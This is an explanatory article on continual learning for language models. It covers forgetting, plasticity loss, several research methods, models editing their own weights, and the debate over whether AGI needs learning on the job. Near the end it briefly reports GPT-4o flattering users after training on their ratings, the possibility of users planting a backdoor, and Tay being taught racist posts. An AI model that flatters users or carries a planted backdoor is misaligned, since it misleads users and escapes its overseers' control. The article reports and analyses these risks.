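After training on A with both weights starting at zero, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0. The loss on B has the same slope for both weights, so training on B lowers them by equal amounts until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The model now does B perfectly, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 1 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and training could have reached them by changing only w₂. It also changed w₁ because the loss on B does not depend on how well the model does A.

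If the program trains on both tasks together, it does reach 1 and −1. Pretraining works roughly this way. It mixes many kinds of text throughout, so a change that helps with one kind but ruins another raises the total loss. After release, however, experience arrives in order, and a week's work may all concern a single subject, such as lamp prices.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, consider these shared weights the fundamental problem. They trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% of its original value.

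### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In one experiment, they trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. They tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not explain the decline.

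One cause is that some units stop responding to their input. Many networks are built from units that output wx + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If w is 1, b is −2 and the input is always between 0 and 1, the output is always 0. A slightly different w or b would still give 0, so the gradient is 0 and training never changes w or b. As more units get stuck, less of the network can learn. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to random values.

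Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn call for opposite remedies. Freezing every weight prevents forgetting but also prevents learning, while resetting the weights to random values restores the ability to learn but erases what the network has learned. Dohare's networks were much smaller than language models, and it is unclear how soon a language model would show a similar decline. The experiments below mostly involve a few tasks or about a thousand facts, which is probably too short a sequence to tell.

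### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, alternating between A and B leads to the weights that solve both. Replay works well, but the amount of material to repeat keeps growing. If a developer trains on 100 new batches, one at a time, and repeats every earlier batch each time, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050 batches instead of 100. Lin and colleagues add that current models go through several rounds of training for different purposes, which makes it harder to decide what to replay.

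James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation in 2017 as a way to protect old abilities without storing old data. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

total loss = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance to A as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs on A. A weight that strongly affects those outputs has a high Fᵢ, so changing it adds a larger penalty. The developer sets λ to choose how strongly to protect old abilities overall.

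In the two-weight model, w₂ has no effect on task A, so F₂ is 0 and F₁ is 1. The total loss is then (w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)². For any positive λ, this is lowest at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, which solves both tasks. The penalty can't do this for the one-weight model. If (λ/2)F is 1, training settles at w = 2.5, which is wrong for both doubling and tripling. A large network is somewhere between these cases, and as it learns more tasks, fewer of its weights remain unimportant to earlier tasks.

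### Self-generated training data

Training on a raw document can teach a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before this training. One likely reason is that next-token prediction teaches the model to continue the passage, while the questions are worded differently.

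Their method, SEAL, has the model write its own study material, called a self-edit. Given the saleswoman's VAT rule, the model might write that a quote to a Swedish hotel with a VAT number should not include VAT, and that a quote to a foreign firm without a VAT number should. The training program then fine-tunes the model on these sentences using LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

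SEAL also uses reinforcement learning to improve the self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each one, tests the copy with questions about the passage, and keeps the self-edit that helped most. It then trains the model to write self-edits more like those it kept. Two rounds of this training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for study material from the much larger GPT-4.1.

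Each trial of a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds would take roughly four to six hours if the trials ran one at a time. The reinforcement learning also needs questions and correct answers for every passage, which a day of office work doesn't produce. SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse.

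### Learning from better-informed answers

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, take advantage of in-context learning. A model often answers better with a good example in its context window, and their method trains it to answer that way without the example. One model plays two roles. The teacher receives a request and an expert's answer to it, while the student receives only the request. The student writes its own answer, and at every token the program compares its probabilities with the teacher's. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference, which the paper defines as

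D = Σ student(y) ln [student(y) / teacher(y)]

where y stands for each possible output. In the earlier VAT example, the model gave a line adding VAT a probability of 0.9 without the saleswoman's correction and 0.02 with it. If adding or omitting the line are the only options, D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.98), or about 3.2. Training would move the 0.9 towards 0.02, and D would approach 0. The assistant would then leave out the VAT on Tuesday with no note to remind it. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results from a version of the formula with student and teacher swapped.)

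This should cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert's answer word for word and so changes many probabilities unrelated to the task. The teacher mostly keeps the model's own phrasing and departs from it where the example matters. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the original model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them as the teacher. The teacher's probabilities were still only about half as far from the original model's as those of a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

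Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could learn new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it had not seen in training. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
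| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed weights, with the right article always supplied | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation almost matched the last method, which gives the model the right article to read. Real retrieval sometimes supplies the wrong text, so knowledge in the weights could work better in practice. But nothing in the table supports changing the weights when a good search would find the fact.

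A stronger reason for changing weights is to teach skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, then tool use, then medical reasoning. The model kept each skill while learning the next when they used self-distillation, whereas its performance on each skill dropped once training moved on when they used ordinary fine-tuning. They claim in the abstract that the model accumulated skills "without performance regression", but acknowledge in the discussion that some loss of earlier abilities remains. The experiment also covered only three skills, far fewer than a person learns in a career.

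The method depends on how well the model learns from examples in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. It needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also needs expert answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. If a user's correction is wrong, the teacher could pass the mistake on to the student. *iSDFT* (2026) raises the related concern that the method treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution at every token. It calls this the "maximum-plasticity choice", since it puts learning new material ahead of keeping old behaviour.

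### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduce interference by choosing which weights to change. They replaced one block in the middle of their 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model reads only the few dozen slots that best match its internal state. Training only the slots that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of them also help with grammar or other general tasks.

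They therefore score each slot with a formula from document search, TF-IDF, which favours words that are common in one document and rare elsewhere:

score = (share of this batch's reads that go to the slot) × ln[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. If N is 1,000, a slot that accounts for 2% of the reads for a new fact but appears in 999 of the ordinary batches scores 0.02 × ln(1001/1000), or about 0.00002. Another slot that accounts for 0.5% of the reads but appears in only nine ordinary batches scores 0.005 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.023. The program therefore updates the second slot, not the first. For single facts, Lin and colleagues got the best results by updating the 500 highest-scoring slots each time.

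After the model was trained on the 1,000 trivia facts with sparse updates, its score on general questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. It learned the new facts at least as well as it did with the other two methods. The comparison is slightly uneven because each method used the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that suited it best. But Lin and colleagues report that the model also forgot less with sparse updates when all three methods used the same optimiser.

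The original experiment needed a model with built-in memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such slots to existing models and again reports minimal forgetting on question-answering tasks, while full fine-tuning severely damaged reasoning. It is less clear how well the approach works for skills, because a fact such as a customer's address can fit into a few slots, but negotiating with that customer probably depends on much of the network.

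None of these experiments resembles several months of real work. Continual Learning Bench comes closer, but its published results include no method that changes the weights.

### Learning while reading

The methods so far train the model in separate sessions. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model with 3 billion weights that trains on a text while reading it. Its attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back at earlier tokens, reaches back only about 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 or so tokens, the model predicts the text it has just read, compares the predictions with the actual words, and updates some of its weights:

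new W = old W − η × (average gradient over the latest 1,000 tokens)

where η sets the size of the step. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates. Once the opening pages are out of attention's reach, the model can use them only through what those updates stored.

Ordinary pretraining prepares a model badly for weight updates during use, because it optimizes the weights to work well as they are, not after an update. Tandon and colleagues therefore include these updates in training. For each training text, the program makes the same updates the model would make in use, measures the loss along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to lower it. To protect existing knowledge, they update only the last quarter of the network's layers during use, and each of these layers also has a second block of weights that stays fixed.

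As texts grew longer, the model continued to match a full-attention model at predicting the next token. At 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast, because the computation per token does not rise with length. But it compresses the text, so it is likely to lose details such as an order number from 100,000 tokens earlier. The method is also closer to a more efficient context window than to lasting memory, because the model starts each text from the same weights and does not carry over what it learned from the previous one. A developer could save the updated weights, but the training prepares the model for one text at a time, not for months of accumulated updates.

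### Nested learning and "sleep"

*Nested Learning* (2025), from researchers at Google, proposes a middle ground between a context window that changes constantly and weights that never change. Its Hope model contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, so the first can take in recent material while the second changes slowly. But the fast block updates ten times for each update of the slow one, and each time it may overwrite something the slow block has not yet stored.

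Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add sleep periods, in which the model takes in no new material and moves knowledge to slower blocks. When a fast block is due for an update, the program calculates the update but does not apply it yet. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and trains only those weights, on text generated by the old model, until the updated model behaves like the old one. The program then applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleep periods had added to the fast block. The older weights in the slower block stay fixed, so this step cannot overwrite them.

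A second stage, called dreaming, extends SEAL. The model writes training texts while randomly chosen parts of the network are switched on to encourage unusual combinations. The program selects promising texts, trains separate copies of the model on them, and rewards the texts that improve a copy's results.

The clearest evidence about forgetting comes from a translation test with Manchu and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. When models learned the two languages one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its earlier gains. Hope kept more of them with each added level of consolidation, and with three levels it nearly matched its results from learning each language alone.

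The improvements over SEAL are less convincing. On questions about newly learned passages, the full system scored 48.9% and SEAL scored 46.7%. Without dreaming, the stage based on SEAL, the system's score fell to 35.7%, so most of its ability to learn facts came from that stage. On simplified ARC puzzles, the full system scored 80% and SEAL scored 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles. With five attempts at each, as in the SEAL experiment, the difference is three attempts out of 40.

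Each sleep also uses up new weights. Behrouz and colleagues suggest including these weights in the model from the start and keeping them switched off until needed. This makes the system easier to build but limits it to a fixed reserve, and they do not show how many months of work it would last.

### Models that edit weights directly

In several experiments in November 2026, language models wrote new values into weights without gradient training. A group at MIT asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra traced the small model's failures to one pattern in its internal signals and removed it by editing 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that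 the edit stopped the small model from repeating itself endlessly, and that Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. The edit therefore seems to have released an ability the model already had.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights. They gave it graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace that blocked gradients. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to compare an edited version with the original. The researchers' software tested the edit on problems the model could not otherwise use during the session, before the model decided whether to submit it.

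In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five. Fan and colleagues then tested the submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The original model scored 57.2%.

| Session | What the edit changed | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A timing setting in seven layers | 57.8% | 0.5, not statistically significant |
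| 2 | One pattern in the second-to-last or last stage of processing | 61.3% | 4.0 |
| 8 | The same timing setting as session 1, by a smaller amount in 48 layers | 63.8% | 6.6 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. The edit in session 2 changed the last of the model's 64 layers. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. This makes the abstract's claim that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions misleading. Fan and colleagues let each submitted edit replace the previous one, so a weaker edit in a ninth session would have lowered the score. The three edits happened to come in ascending order of score, which three unrelated results would do one time in six.

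The best edit helped partly by reducing the number of answers that ran out of space. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. Reducing such failures is an improvement, but it is different from learning something new. The model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one weight matrix with noise. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems, the repaired copy solved 33%, and the undamaged model solved 58.5%. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

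Ling and colleagues did let edits build on each other. Qwen3.5-0.8B proposed a change to its own weights, a program kept the change if it improved results on practice questions, and the edited model proposed the next one. The best of many runs raised MATH500 accuracy from 7.0% to 32.2%, with gains over several rounds, but runs chosen in advance with one version of the setup gained an average of 7.7 points.

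The model showed little understanding of what it was doing. It mostly edited whichever weights came first in the list, and it explained one of the edits that the program kept with "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from the end of one of its own answers to a practice question. When Ling and colleagues replaced the model's proposals with random edits, the best result was about as good on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but worse on MATH500. Letting the edited model propose the next change was not clearly better than using the original model every time. The gains came largely from trying many edits and keeping the ones that happened to work, and there is little sign that the model got better at improving itself.

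### Retraining on usage data

Companies already use records of people's work to change their models' weights, but they do so between versions. OpenAI, for example, may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on its business customers' data. Developers select and filter these records, combine them with other training data, test the resulting model and release it to everyone.

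Training on user feedback can also teach a model unwanted behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thought the ratings had probably contributed, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

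The cycle can be short. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit by rewarding suggestions that users accept and penalising those they reject. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

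At that speed, Cursor's method still differs from continual learning, mostly in what the model learns and for whom. It finds habits that suit many programmers on one narrow task with a clear signal of success. The saleswoman's VAT rule concerns one firm, and she may mention it only once. A developer training a shared model might filter it out as too rare, with good reason, because the rule could be wrong for a customer in another country. It might also be confidential.

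A separate set of weights for each customer would avoid these problems but cost more. At two bytes per weight, a 27-billion-weight model takes up 54 gigabytes, so full copies for 100,000 customers would need 5.4 petabytes. LoRA would need far less storage, because only the small added matrices would be separate for each customer. Testing would be harder to reduce. The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every new version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it. A company could do this for a few releases a year, but hardly for 100,000 personal models that change every day.

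## Whether human-level intelligence requires learning after deployment

Most employees do their jobs much better after a year than in their first week. Some researchers think AI can't match people until it can also improve on the job, while others expect models with fixed weights to match them. Part of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. Long-term memory storage is one of the ten abilities in the AGI Score, so a system that scores zero on it cannot reach 100%. Definitions based on work require only that a system can do the work, which may or may not require continued learning.

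### Patel's argument from the workplace

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that it must. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models for his show. He had them tidy automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. His argument has three steps:

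1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.
2. Current models cannot do this, because what they learn in a session disappears when it ends or survives only as a summary.
3. Models will therefore not replace most office workers until they can learn on the job.

Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that companies would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because data on those tasks is easy to collect.

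The conclusion also requires that nothing else can replace learning on the job. Patel defends this assumption with a thought experiment in which a student tries to play the saxophone, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first attempt.

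The example is convincing about physical skill, but it fits a language model poorly because the model has had far more training than a beginner. A closer comparison is an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and reads notes on its arrangements. She would probably play acceptably on the first night and better after a month. Patel's argument is about that later improvement, which must vary a lot between jobs.

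Henry Molaison, who could not form new lasting memories of events, shows that practice and notes preserve different things. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. A model with a file of notes is in the opposite position. It can read that it has done a task many times, but it has gained no skill from the practice. The lamp saleswoman's VAT rule fits in a note, but Patel's video editors improved by noticing many small things about his audience, most of which they might struggle to write down.

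### The December revision and what followed

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that in 2026 laboratories would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. Human-level learning might then take another 5 to 10 years, until about 2031 to 2036, which is consistent with his earlier date of 2032.

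He changed his mind more about the consequences. In June he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once researchers had solved the problem, though he thought a flawed early version would come first. By December he expected gradual improvement, like the progress in in-context learning since GPT-3, with rival laboratories soon copying each advance. He also expected that by 2030 models would learn much better on the job but still not automate all office work, because they would turn out to lack other abilities. He therefore treats lasting learning as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, which he defines as the complete automation of about 95% of office jobs.

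Others were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

By late November 2026, no leading laboratory seemed to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing while a customer uses it. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel still described such models as a future technology. Laboratories had improved how models with fixed weights take and use notes, and by October the best of these models benefited somewhat from practising a board game. Start-ups were trying to go further, including Engram, which is featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Its founders want to train a team's knowledge into a model's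 weights so that the model has a long-serving employee's knowledge of the company.

Patel's prediction for 2026 was therefore correct only if better notes count as continual learning. He probably wouldn't count them, since he argues that AI cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to write itself text files between sessions. Douglas's prediction looks wrong whether or not better notes count.

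### Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a stronger claim than Patel. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues that "all learning is continual" and that people needed the term "continual learning" only after the field began treating learning as a separate phase. On this view, intelligence consists largely of learning from experience in pursuit of a goal, so a model with fixed weights lacks a central part of it. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

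His main reason is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. Suppose 2% of the facts a firm relies on change each month. A model that knew all of them at release would be right about roughly 78% of them after a year (0.98¹²). This is a good argument for updating the system somehow, but giving the model a file of current facts might be enough. The case for changing the weights is stronger when the best way of doing the work changes, such as when customers' tastes shift and a designer's judgment has to change with them.

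Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that resets little-used units, which he and Shibhansh Dohare tested in 2024. Their experiment showed that resetting preserves the ability to learn new things, but did not show that it protects old knowledge.

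In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel summarised Sutton's position as being that language models cannot learn on the job at any scale, that AI therefore needs a new architecture, and that an agent with that architecture would need no separate training phase. Patel later answered on the podcast that language models will probably reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton wants. He compared them to fossil fuels, which were not a dead end for civilisation even though they are not renewable.

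Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, regards the lack of lasting learning as one defect among several. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember, but also that models aren't intelligent enough, handle too few kinds of input and are poor at using computers. He expected all this to take about a decade to fix. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* paraphrases the basis for this estimate as 15 years of experience with predictions, averaged into a feeling.

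Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the usual idea of AGI does not describe people accurately. Turing Post quotes him as saying that "the human being is not an AGI", because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. In the same November 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that models generalise much worse than people do. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for only 100 but also does well. He expected the second student to have the better career, and thought current models resembled the first.

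Generalising from experience and retaining it are separate problems. Even if the saleswoman's assistant could safely change its weights after every correction, it might generalise poorly and learn to leave VAT off a quote to a hotel in Sweden but still add it to one for a shop in Denmark. She would then have to correct it country by country, whereas a new colleague would probably understand the first time. Preventing forgetting would therefore achieve only part of what Patel wants. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, drew a similar distinction in reply to Patel. He thought reinforcement learning could work much like human learning on the job, but that models learn too little from each experience and judge their own performance too unreliably. He considered both shortcomings differences of degree.

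### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

Mowshowitz disputes the assumption that nothing can replace learning in the weights. Transformer quotes his view that language models would transform the economy even if they stayed near their current level without continual learning. Patel complained that a model's suggestions for an essay improved after he rewrote the first few paragraphs, but that the improvement was gone in the next session. Mowshowitz suggested saving a collection of such rewrites and supplying them every time. Patel also complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement because a summary had dropped the reason for it. A comment in the program could preserve the reason.

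An agent can also save programs. Mowshowitz answered the saxophone example by claiming that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument. A later copy of a model could run such a program without practice. This works well for skills that someone can specify exactly, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, but helps little with judging which joke an audience will like.

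The same dispute arose over *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post by the researcher Steven Byrnes. A commenter pointed out that a model can write itself a note about where to look first the next time it meets a certain kind of bug. Byrnes did not think such notes were adequate for real continual learning. *When Memories Get Good* is more hopeful, predicting that ordinary note-taking will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, partly because newer models are better at ignoring notes that don't apply. In its tests, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning it.

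A very long context window would reduce the need to choose what to write down. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year and treats this growth as a possible route to continual learning. In the earlier example, a million tokens held 35 working days of the saleswoman's messages and meetings. Thirty million would hold 1,050 working days, or about four years.

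In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so reading a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, and a text 30 times as long takes 900 times as many. Epoch AI accepts that long contexts could be too slow or expensive without much better hardware and algorithms. The growth of context windows also seems to have slowed. The publication Transformer reported in early 2026 that several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, but Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about two million.

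### Machines that learn differently

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks Patel is wrong to ask for models that learn like people. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that developers have stopped trying to copy human intelligence and are improving the systems they have as fast as they can. He writes that language models already reason, though not like people, and that they will also learn continually in their own way. He expects larger and better systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method for it. He also considers current models to be AGI already, so he asks only whether the lack of lasting learning will slow progress.

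Lambert is right that the mechanism shouldn't matter to a definition based on what a system can do. If an assistant with fixed weights and excellent notes did as well after six months as a human colleague, it would satisfy Patel's own description of the video editor. But Lambert offers only his impression that ChatGPT's memory has improved and a forecast that it will improve much more, without measuring whether an assistant can do this. He also quotes Chollet, who asked Patel how learning on the fly differs from adapting to a new task. One difference is how long the result lasts, since a model that adapts to a new game in an afternoon may have to adapt again the next day.

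Another reply is that models can learn through frequent retraining and, unlike people, can combine the experience of many copies. If 1,000 copies of a model each work for one day, the developer can collect 1,000 days of experience, about four working years, and train it into the next version, so that every copy benefits. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach widely used skills, such as operating a browser, only once, and he expects AGI to share knowledge between copies. He objects that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company or even one laboratory.

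Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist whose work had included looking at microscope slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a standard problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel objected that it would not be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task. A person learns such things from a colleague's explanation and a little experience. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* similarly argues that if Anthropic trained each monthly version of its model on successful Claude Code sessions, the result might be a very powerful coding agent, but this would not be continual learning.

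The strength of the objection depends on how much work retraining takes. Five hours of an engineer's time is too much for a task that takes the biologist ten minutes a week, but it might be worthwhile for one that occupies twenty people. If models could prepare their own examples and run the training without help, retraining would be worthwhile for smaller tasks and would become more like learning on the job. Patel considered this possibility in June 2025 and thought it sounded very hard.

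### Whether automated researchers could supply the missing part

Even if lasting learning is necessary for AGI, AI might help invent it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected AI to take over programming first and then speed up research on everything else, including learning methods. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel gave even odds by 2032. Kokotajlo told Patel in 2025 that this was their only serious disagreement.

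Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He compared the plan to a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. But a tool can help produce an ability that it lacks. A system that relies on notes is also better suited to research on learning methods than to most jobs, because the experiments run on computers, many produce a score within hours, and earlier results are available as papers and code. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder. Epoch AI considers continual learning crucial for developing research intuition, which supports Patel's view.

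Patel also notes that laboratories pay to train models in specific skills, such as making slides and building financial models in Excel. He reasons that they would not need to teach these skills one at a time if they expected to automate AI research soon. This is weak evidence of their expectations, because a laboratory might want a financial product to sell next year whatever it expects later. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site made this point about OpenAI. Another reader suggested that training on enough varied tasks might teach models how to learn. Researchers could test this by checking whether models trained on more kinds of task pick up an unfamiliar one faster after release.

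### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Developers can change a released model's weights. Cursor, for example, frequently updates its code-suggestion model. But developers cannot yet train a general model on months of varied work and be confident that it will keep its old abilities. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that existing methods still depend on people to supply neatly packaged data. An AI that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem it was trying to solve.

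Even if researchers solved these problems, there would still be practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. One is the cost of serving users. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same reading for many users at once. If the reading takes 20 milliseconds and the calculation for each user takes another 0.1, serving one user takes 20.1 milliseconds per token. Serving 200 users who share the weights takes 40 milliseconds, or 0.2 each, about a hundredth as much. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is producing more than 2,400 texts at the same time, and that a person with a private set of weights might cost 100 times as much to serve, or more. A large company with its own weights could generate enough traffic to avoid most of the extra cost. Small added matrices like LoRA's would also help, provided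 they could hold enough of what the model learned.

Learning after deployment also raises a privacy problem, because a model trained on one customer's work might repeat it to another. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including people's names and contact details. Removing a fact from a model's weights is much harder than deleting a note from a file, because the same weights store many other things.

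Users can also teach a model bad behaviour. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Tay is an imperfect example because some of the worst posts repeated what users had told it to say, which required no learning. But a model that trained on everyone's feedback would give hostile users more lasting influence. Patel raises the possibility that they could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave for everyone.

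Safety testing also depends on fixed weights. A test result describes the version tested, so it may soon be out of date if the model changes every day. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that keep learning. The abstract of the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) states that many methods for making models behave as intended also assume a single, unchanging model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the same concern and suggests that models that learn by updating their weights may be closer than most people assume.

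The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, will not apply before December 2027. They require an assessment before a system goes on the market and a new one after a "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original assessment. The Act therefore permits learning after release but favours learning with predictable limits, and nobody could fully describe in advance what a general assistant will learn from its users. Patel proposes inspecting developers every month or quarter instead of concentrating on release. A developer that updates its system daily could release about 90 versions between quarterly inspections.

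Despite these reasons, the absence of a product with reliable lasting learning is better evidence that the methods are not ready than that developers are holding them back, because developers would profit from offering it. At present, a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. If the model had spent months learning how her firm works, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee, and the developer could charge more. Patel adds that if models come to improve mainly through real use, laboratories may subsidise customers who let models train on their work. A laboratory that could provide reliable lasting learning at a reasonable cost would therefore have a strong incentive to sell it, at least to large companies.

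Mark Girolami, a co-founder of the start-up Devotion AI Labs, disagrees in part. He told Tech.eu that the problem lies mostly in how companies design and deploy AI and is not necessarily a basic limit of the models. His company plans to leave the large model's weights fixed and continuously train small models on an organisation's work, so that they can improve the prompts the large model receives. This might answer questions that documents may not, such as which of five conflicting data sources the finance team trusts. Girolami has a financial interest in this approach, and Tech.eu reports commercial discussions with large European companies but no test results.

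### What company earnings can show

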